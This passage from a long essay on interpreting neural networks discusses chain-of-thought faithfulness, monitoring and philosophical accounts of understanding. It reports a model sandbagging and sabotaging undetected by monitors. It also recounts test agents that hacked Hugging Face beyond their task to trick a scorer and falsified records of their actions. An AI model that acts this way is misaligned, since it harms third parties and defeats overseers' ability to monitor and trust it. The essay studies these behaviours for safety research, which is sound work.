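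More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that had changed their answers, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. References to the hint were far more common in the working (about 87.5 per cent) than in the final answer (about 28.6 per cent), so a user who sees only the answer will usually miss them. Small differences between such studies may mean little, because rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three automatic judging methods to the same 10,276 cases.

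Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that working which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network does many things at once, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave some out. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the affected answers failed the hint test. But in many of these cases the answer changed when they replaced the working with three dots, so the working had helped produce the original answer.

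They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in a line of data, extra attempts hardly helped. Even the figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would reach

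1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

and a user normally sees one attempt.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out differs from saying something false, but in these experiments the model leaves out the thing that changed its answer. The lender's letter was incomplete in the same way, because it didn't mention the capital letters. The hint test may still make models' accounts look less faithful than they are in ordinary use, where nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, but at fairly low rates.

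### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A hint such as "the answer is A" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything. Planning to sabotage a project is more complicated, and a model would probably have to do some of it in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, therefore treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report.

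The researchers chose mathematical problems that the models could not solve or guess, and supplied clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. They counted a clue as needing written working if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1 per cent or less when it had to respond at once. They examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly failed both to show the main steps of its reasoning and to mention the clue.

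This standard is more lenient than Chen and colleagues'. Suppose the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model that claims to have seen these numbers in a dream, and then correctly works out 23, would pass. When METR required models to admit that they were using a clue, they were unreliable even with difficult clues. The experiment supports the claim that models write down the steps they need, but not that they are honest about where those steps come from.

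METR also gave a second model the first model's written reasoning, without the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first had used a clue. The second model recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. A monitor like this is valuable when misconduct is common or somebody can check every alarm. If one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, the monitor will raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

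Later evidence is less favourable. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring failed in some cases where the model demonstrably needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

OpenAI relies on monitors that read chains of thought, so it measures monitorability, the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains evidence of its misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its new model GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying model card, quoted by the technology site The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that OpenAI ran its tests both with and without pushing the model to evade the monitors.

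According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating content in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit METR's argument. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

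METR's argument also assumes that models can do only limited reasoning between one written word and the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) is about looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before they write anything. The safety experts in the article were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer put their reasoning into words.

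### Reports on a model's own activations

Some researchers have tested more directly whether models can report on their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations for a concept and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might do this, and he asked whether it noticed anything. When he added the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported that something was there before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern, so it had not simply inferred this from its own words.

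Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It missed weak injections, and strong ones tended to make its output confused. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

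The model's claim about what it had meant therefore depended partly on its activations, but the reason it gave was made up, like the reasons given by the people who defended the wrong photograph. The experiments are evidence that a model's reports can draw on its internal state, but they don't show that any particular report does. Naming one injected concept is also far easier for a model than explaining how it reached an answer.

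Training can improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained language models to choose between options, such as flats or loans, using a randomly chosen weight for each attribute. The researchers never told the models the weights, but the models could report them with some accuracy. Practice at reporting, with feedback, made the reports more accurate, even for kinds of choice the models had not practised on.

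In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues taught models to describe their own features, to predict what would happen if researchers swapped certain activations, and to say which parts of the input had influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But the training examples came from existing interpretability methods, so a model trained this way may also learn those methods' mistakes.

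Another approach is to give one model's activations to a second model, a decoder, which describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained general-purpose decoders. Users can ask these decoders questions about the activations, such as what word the first model is hiding. On all four of the team's main tests, the best decoders matched or beat other methods that use activations.

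The main danger is that a decoder will produce a sensible description that is not based on the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues examined earlier decoders and found that a decoder could do well on the usual tests without access to the first model's internals. The descriptions often reflected information from the decoder rather than from the first model.

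A natural language autoencoder partly guards against this. It pairs the decoder with another model that has to rebuild the activations from the description, so a description with no information about them will score badly. But a good score doesn't require every sentence to be true, because the rebuilding model can learn to ignore invented details. Šekrst and Geld argue that these systems identify what is in the activations without explaining the model's behaviour. To learn whether something the decoder mentions affected the answer, researchers still have to change it and see what happens, as they did with Texas and California.

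### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To help find out why, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and chains of thought.

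OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because they contained mistakes. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

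The explanation has the form Dray required, because learning about the scorer made sense given the agents' mistaken belief. It is less clear why they expected to find anything at Hugging Face, and METR reports that many had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

To see how common each motive was, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed for each. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 attackers, in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. But an agent can mention a consideration without acting on it, which was Davidson's point about reasons, so the investigators also asked for each attacker's main motive. This was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent, though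 METR thinks the two were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' behaviour also gives the account some support. Several risked failing their own exercises to collect information about the scorer for the others. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs used in the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack after others found no connection. METR adds that this organiser may simply have run out of budget.

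There is also some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. Many of them tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them. They also wrote down things that counted against them. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the experiments with hints show that a model can write freely about some influences on it and omit others.

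METR calls its answers preliminary. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not have time to check the motive labels in detail, and they could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

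An intervention would test the motive better than more reading. One could give new agents the same impossible exercises in a sealed copy of the environment, truthfully tell half of them that nothing would check their transcripts, and see whether that half focused less on the scorer. But about 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and the investigators could not query it.

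## Whether the understanding is actual or only possible, and whose it is

If the AI agents that read most of the transcripts for METR had made no mistakes, there would have been a correct account of the attack on Hugging Face, even though no person had followed most of the evidence for it. Whether anyone would have understood the attack depends on what understanding is and on who or what can have it.

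The same doubt affects the claim that people "can" understand a network, since understanding can be possible when nobody has it yet. The network may contain an algorithm that nobody has found. Somebody may have an account of how the network could have reached its answer, without knowing whether it did so that way. Or a correct account may be in a file that nobody has read.

### Structure that nobody has found

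The small networks that learned modular addition were already using waves and circles before Nanda and colleagues examined them. Anyone who had trained such a network earlier would have had an algorithm that people can follow, but would have known nothing about it. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism implies only that other networks also have algorithms people can follow. It doesn't include a method for finding them or an estimate of how long the search will take.

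### How a network could have reasoned

William Dray held that to explain an action is to show that it was the thing to do. He also described another kind of explanation, which he called explaining how-possibly. In his example, a man hears that an avalanche has destroyed the resort he visits every year, and says this is impossible because those hills never get enough snow for a decent day's skiing. A friend tells him that the winter was more severe than any before it, and he stops being puzzled. The friend has not shown that an avalanche was bound to happen, or even likely, as Hempel would have required. Dray thought such an explanation complete because it removes the reason for believing that the event could not have happened.

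Similarly, someone might ask how Caesar could have invaded Italy with a single legion. Part of the answer is that Pompey's best troops were in Spain. This explains how the invasion was possible but not why Caesar chose it.

Later philosophers of biology, including Robert Brandon, treated how-possibly explanations as unfinished. In their view, such an explanation describes a process that would have produced the result but may not be the one that did. It becomes a how-actually explanation if evidence shows that the process occurred. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) argues that epistemic, modal and ontic versions all have a role in science. Roughly, these concern what we have reason to expect, what is possible, and which causes are at work. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes explaining how something is possible from merely showing that it is possible.

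In modular addition, for example, a trained network that gets the sums right shows that a network of its size can add. The clock algorithm, which combines the angles of the two numbers, explains how it can. Whether any trained network does add that way depends on what happens inside it, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Even if they are right, the clock is still a good explanation of how such a network could add. Claude's story about carrying the one has the same status, since it explains how somebody could get 95.

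How-possibly explanations are sometimes all that people want. Someone may doubt that a model that produces one token at a time could plan a rhyme. Pointing out that the model can represent the rhyming word in its activations before it writes the line is a complete answer, in Dray's sense. That answer holds even if the model doesn't always plan, but it doesn't explain how the model wrote a particular poem, which requires what Weber called causal adequacy.

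Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, raise this issue for networks used as models of the brain. An image network shows that layers of simple units can learn categories such as "chair" from examples, so perhaps brains learn them that way too. But changing a few pixels can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, a mistake people don't make. The network may therefore show only how a brain could form concepts.

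The philosopher Emily Sullivan proposes that a model gives actual rather than only possible understanding when evidence links it to what it models. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people move house when more than 70 per cent of their neighbours belong to another group, and mixed neighbourhoods end up divided. The model explains segregation in a real city only if people there move for that reason. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence on this point link uncertainty. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that we know which process Schelling's model follows because he built it in, whereas we don't know which process an opaque network follows. This is a serious problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about tumours from a network that classifies them. It matters less for reconstruction, where the network is the thing to explain and the researchers know what process their account describes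 because they wrote it. Their link uncertainty is about whether the network takes the steps in the account, and they can reduce it by intervening on the network.

### Ability or grasp

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do with a how-actually explanation of a network in order to understand the network.

One tradition treats understanding as an ability. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers a pupil who learns to continue a series of numbers. A formula may occur to the pupil, or he may feel sure of himself, but neither amounts to understanding if he can't go on correctly. Wittgenstein remarks that the word "understands" is used much like "can". Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compares such mental capacities to the brittleness of glass, which is brittle even if it never breaks. According to Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016),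 someone who understands why something is so must be able to follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that understanding a thing means having a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways.

On the other view, a person understands only if she has grasped an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) write in *What is Interpretability?* that most recent accounts of understanding require both an explanation and something that depends on the person. Michael Strevens holds that the person must grasp a correct explanation, and he treats grasping as a psychological state, while Kareem Khalifa treats it as a cognitive state resembling scientific knowledge.

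A receptionist who has handed in thousands of forms to the lender with the caps-lock network might be able to tell which ones it will refuse without ever having wondered why. Strevens would say that she doesn't understand the refusals. An ability theorist can credit her with one relevant ability, but not with those on Hills's list. The two views become more similar when philosophers explain grasping, because they usually do so by listing abilities.

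Neither view requires a person to be using her understanding at the moment. Aristotle distinguished someone who could learn grammar from someone who knows it but isn't thinking about it. Only the second person already has the ability. An ability theorist can likewise say that an engineer still understands a network while she is asleep, but not that an engineer understands a network she could have studied but never did.

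Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, puts similar distinctions into a logic in which understanding comes in degrees and belongs to particular agents. Let t : φ mean that t is an explanation of φ, and let K_i mean "agent i knows that". Three claims are then easy to confuse:

∃t (t : φ)

K_i ∃t (t : φ)

∃t K_i (t : φ)

The top line means that φ has an explanation. The middle line means that i knows it has one, and the bottom line means that i knows, of some particular t, that it explains φ. Wei's work builds on an earlier logic that uses the bottom line to represent knowing why. Understanding why φ is true also requires an explanation of why t explains φ. An applicant may know that the lender's network refused her because she typed in capitals. To understand the refusal, she must also see that capitals had this effect because their weight of 3 takes anyone past the limit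 of 2.5.

### Six abilities

In 2024, Timo Speith and colleagues proposed an ability account designed for research on explainable AI. They wanted a notion of understanding that several disciplines could share, that fitted different users, that experimenters could measure, and that showed how understanding serves aims such as fairness. They arrived at six clusters of abilities, which apply as follows to the company that ranked April's job application:

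| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The personnel manager can tell that a number on his screen is April's rank. |
| Assessing | April can tell whether her race or sex counted against her. |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can tell in advance roughly where April will rank. |
| Intervening | April can change her application to rank higher, or a developer can make the system fairer. |
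| Explaining | The developer can say which parts of the system produced the rank and how they interact. |
| Designing | A developer can specify, part by part, a system that does the job. |

The abilities near the bottom of the table are usually harder to acquire, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order isn't strict, since a developer may be able to explain how a ranking came about without knowing enough about the job to assess the ranking. Training a network doesn't count as designing it, because the developer hasn't specified how the parts work. The researcher who set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand came much closer to designing one.

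The table also helps explain why people ask for different kinds of reconstruction. Those who put prediction and control first want a reconstruction that lets people predict and intervene, and Páez's test of successful use fits this view. Those who hold the algorithmic view want one that lets people explain and, in the strictest form of the view, design. Giving reasons mostly helps people assess.

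A critic may object that abilities are only a consequence of understanding, since someone who understands a system perfectly may be unable to speak or use a keyboard. A person may also seem to have an ability without understanding anything, because she has memorized an explanation or made a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues answer that such a person isn't really explaining or predicting, so experimenters should ask people to rephrase explanations and to predict a range of altered cases. They don't claim to have found the essence of understanding. Their account is a good guide to testing, but it doesn't fully settle how to judge someone whose abilities depend on a tool.

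### What "interpretable" means

A model can be interpretable even if nobody has interpreted it, just as sugar is soluble before it dissolves. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote two definitions. In the first, a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either by looking at them or through an explanation. In the second, interpretability aims to describe a system's internals in a way "understandable to humans". Both definitions concern what people could understand, but neither specifies which people, and a developer may find a model interpretable that a doctor cannot follow at all.

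Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to accept its result). The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The caps-lock network is opaque to an applicant on Monday but may be transparent to her on Tuesday, once someone shows her the weights. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because computers carry out too many steps too quickly for any person or group to check them all.

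Whether a language model's answers are essentially opaque to people depends on which elements are relevant, and the definition alone doesn't specify this. Humphreys observes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. If every multiplication in the model is relevant, then each of its answers is essentially opaque, and no list of features will change that. If only the features and their connections are relevant, a person might come to know all the relevant elements of a particular answer.

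Erasmus and colleagues argue that networks are already explainable, because the usual philosophical theories of explanation apply to them. For example, one can explain why a medical network assigned a scan to a class by deducing the assignment from the values of the scan, the weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. They argue that a deduction a million times longer would still be an explanation, but people couldn't understand it. Interpreting an explanation means using it to produce another that is easier to understand. If an explanation mentions a variable v, an interpreter may find out that v stands for white tissue on the scan and replace the letter with those words. Other interpretations simplify the explanation or restrict it to one patient.

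Beisbart and Räz object that this departs from ordinary usage. They say that researchers want to understand a model and what it does, and don't usually start with an explanation that needs interpreting. Most researchers do talk that way. But anyone who has the weights also has the complete arithmetic behind every output, and replacing "feature 31,164" with "Hebrew text" is very like replacing v with "white tissue". So the account of Erasmus and colleagues describes the labelling of features rather well.

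### A million correct labels

Suppose an AI system labels a million features of a language model, every label is correct, and no person has read any of them. This is partly realistic, since Claude has labelled features taken from Claude, though with some mistakes. At ten seconds a label, a person would need about 2,800 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work, to read the list.

For Strevens and Khalifa, nobody understands the model any better than before, because nobody has grasped anything in the file. Hills would agree, since nobody has gained the abilities she lists. The engineers are like Aristotle's person who could learn grammar. The model is still opaque to all of them by Humphreys's definition, though it will become a little less so to the first who starts reading. But on Erasmus and colleagues' account, the system has already done much of the interpretation. The model may also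 now be interpretable in the sense that Beisbart and Räz quote, because people could use the labels to understand its operations. An engineer who calls the model interpretable and one who says nobody understands it can therefore both be right.

The labels also wouldn't show which features led to which answer. Somebody who read the whole file would learn what the model represents. Beisbart and Räz mention objectual understanding, which concerns a subject as a whole and may not require an explanation, as when a classification helps a biologist understand a group of species. The reader of the file could understand the model in this way and still be unable to explain any of its refusals.

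The harder case is an engineer who has read none of the feature labels but has a good search tool. If asked which features were active when the model refused a request, she can give twelve correct labels within a minute. It seems better to say that she can quickly come to understand the refusal than that she understood it all along, though her reliable answers would support the second description if abilities are what matter. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a man with a failing memory believes what is in the notebook he always carries. But he wrote those entries himself and relies on them without questioning them, whereas the engineer has never seen the labels.

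She does know that the file is correct, so she knows that it contains part of an explanation, which puts her on the middle line of the three formulas above. Wei's logic also has a rule for explanations joined by "or". If lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire, then "one of those four" is true but doesn't identify the cause. The rule grades a joined explanation lower than the weaker of its parts, so an explanation with enough alternatives supports no understanding at all. "It is somewhere in these million labels" is an explanation of that sort. Once she has read the twelve labels and followed how those features produced the refusal, she understands that refusal, but she understands the rest of the model about as little as before.

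### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians met a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then worked for over a thousand hours to show that the map cannot contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

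In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what "proof" means. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and check it. No one had done this for the computer's part, or could. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, which we would not call proving. Trusting a computer is better only because we have evidence that computers are reliable, and he considered that evidence empirical, like the evidence that a laboratory instrument is reliable.

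Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, and that a proof nobody can check may still be a proof. Likewise, an account of a network can be faithful even if nobody has read it, though people will need other evidence that it is faithful. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the four-colour proof in which a computer had checked every logical step. This gave mathematicians better evidence for the theorem, but they still couldn't survey the proof.

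In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston suggested that the dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that mathematicians also wanted to understand why it is true. They understand the strategy and can explain it to a student in an afternoon, but they don't understand the individual cases or why all of them turn out the same way. The engineers with a million unread labels are worse off, because they have no strategy that connects the labels to what the model does.

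Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) report in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that the same concern has recently returned. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. The Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a vision of science "that centers human understanding". Zhu and colleagues argue that human understanding would remain valuable even if AI produced and checked results more reliably than people could, because people would still have to decide what they want, deliberate together and satisfy their curiosity.

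### Understanding in groups and machines

Some proofs produced without computers are too long for one person to understand. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, but at least one person has understood each part. Humphreys thinks computer simulations are opaque for a different reason, since they contain steps that nobody has gone through.

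A group could divide up the million labels as mathematicians divided up the classification. If a hundred engineers read 10,000 labels each, they would finish in about a week. Whether the group then understands the model's features depends on how its members work together. Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a capacity of a group whose members understand complementary parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can maintain the capacity as people leave. They add that a repository containing an answer is only a resource. If twenty features led to an answer and were spread at random over the engineers' shares, about eighteen engineers would have to pool what they know. If the engineers never talk to one another, each understands only a fragment and nobody can follow the answer.

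Under this definition, a company can understand a model that none of its employees understands, without having a group mind. The company may lose that understanding when it lays off staff, even if it keeps the file of labels.

The understanding could also belong to the system that wrote the labels. In 2016, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues proposed testing any agent's understanding of a phenomenon, human or not, by whether the agent can predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. If understanding is an ability, a labelling system that passed those tests would understand the model's features. Strevens's account requires a psychological state, so the answer would depend on whether the system has any. Zhu and colleagues set this question aside and point out that an AI's explanation doesn't by itself produce understanding in a person.

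For a doctor deciding whether to follow a network's advice, this last point matters more than whether the machine understands. When an AI system understands the network and she doesn't, she can rely on what it tells her if she has good evidence that it is competent and honest, as patients rely on doctors. METR's investigators were in a similar position with the agents that read the transcripts for them.

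### Measurements of what people grasp

Researchers can measure whether anyone has understood an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, found 32 papers that tested people on explanations of machine-learning models. The studies measured whether people could work out the right answer to the task, recognise when the model was wrong, or predict the model's output. The most direct test of whether they understand the model is prediction, in which experimenters usually show people some explanations and ask what the model will output for an input. The results across the field are mixed, and some are negative.

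In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people on a very simple model, which estimated the prices of New York flats by adding up either two or eight weighted facts about each one. In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied examples and then guessed what the model would predict for new flats. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the inputs and the model's estimates. The people who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted it best. Those who saw all eight weights had a complete and correct account of the model, but they did no better than those who saw none.

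People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Around 30 students made more than 2,100 predictions of what two models would do, before and after seeing explanations. One model judged film reviews, and the other guessed people's incomes from facts about them. Some questions used new inputs, and others used altered versions of inputs the students had just seen. For the income model, the students were right about 71 per cent of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by about 11 percentage points. A combination of several methods raised it by less than one point. For film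 reviews, no method clearly helped on average across both kinds of question.

Maps of the important regions of a picture gave a smaller benefit. Páez cites an experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues with 64 participants. Those who saw such maps correctly predicted the network's output for about 61 per cent of new pictures, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw none.

People do better when the question is about one part of a network. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing natural photographs, and 82 per cent after seeing artificial images generated for this purpose. The two photographs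 were extreme cases, which made the choice easier. The experiment is still good evidence that people can grasp what single units respond to, but it doesn't show that they could predict the network's answers from thousands of such units.

Chen and colleagues partly explain the mixed results. They prove, within their framework, that an explanation derived from a model can help people predict the model's output, but can't help them recognise its mistakes unless they bring relevant intuitions. In their experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, and also when the researchers disguised the task so that participants couldn't use their intuitions. A map that highlights a dark spot on a scan may therefore help a radiologist, who knows what tumours look like, but mislead a patient who doesn't.

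People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked 16 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and flush toilets. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested the explanation, such as how to pick a lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later experiments they found that people were much less overconfident about facts, such as the capitals of countries, than about how things work.

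Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found the same illusion with explanations of AI. They showed people without a technical background, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, how much each factor had contributed to each of a model's predictions. The participants formed a picture of how the whole model behaved, but their confidence in it dropped once the researchers tested them. The ratings that Hase and Bansal's students gave to explanations did not predict which ones had helped. An engineer who finds a page of feature labels perfectly clear has therefore learned little about how well she understands the model, and will find out more by predicting what it does next.
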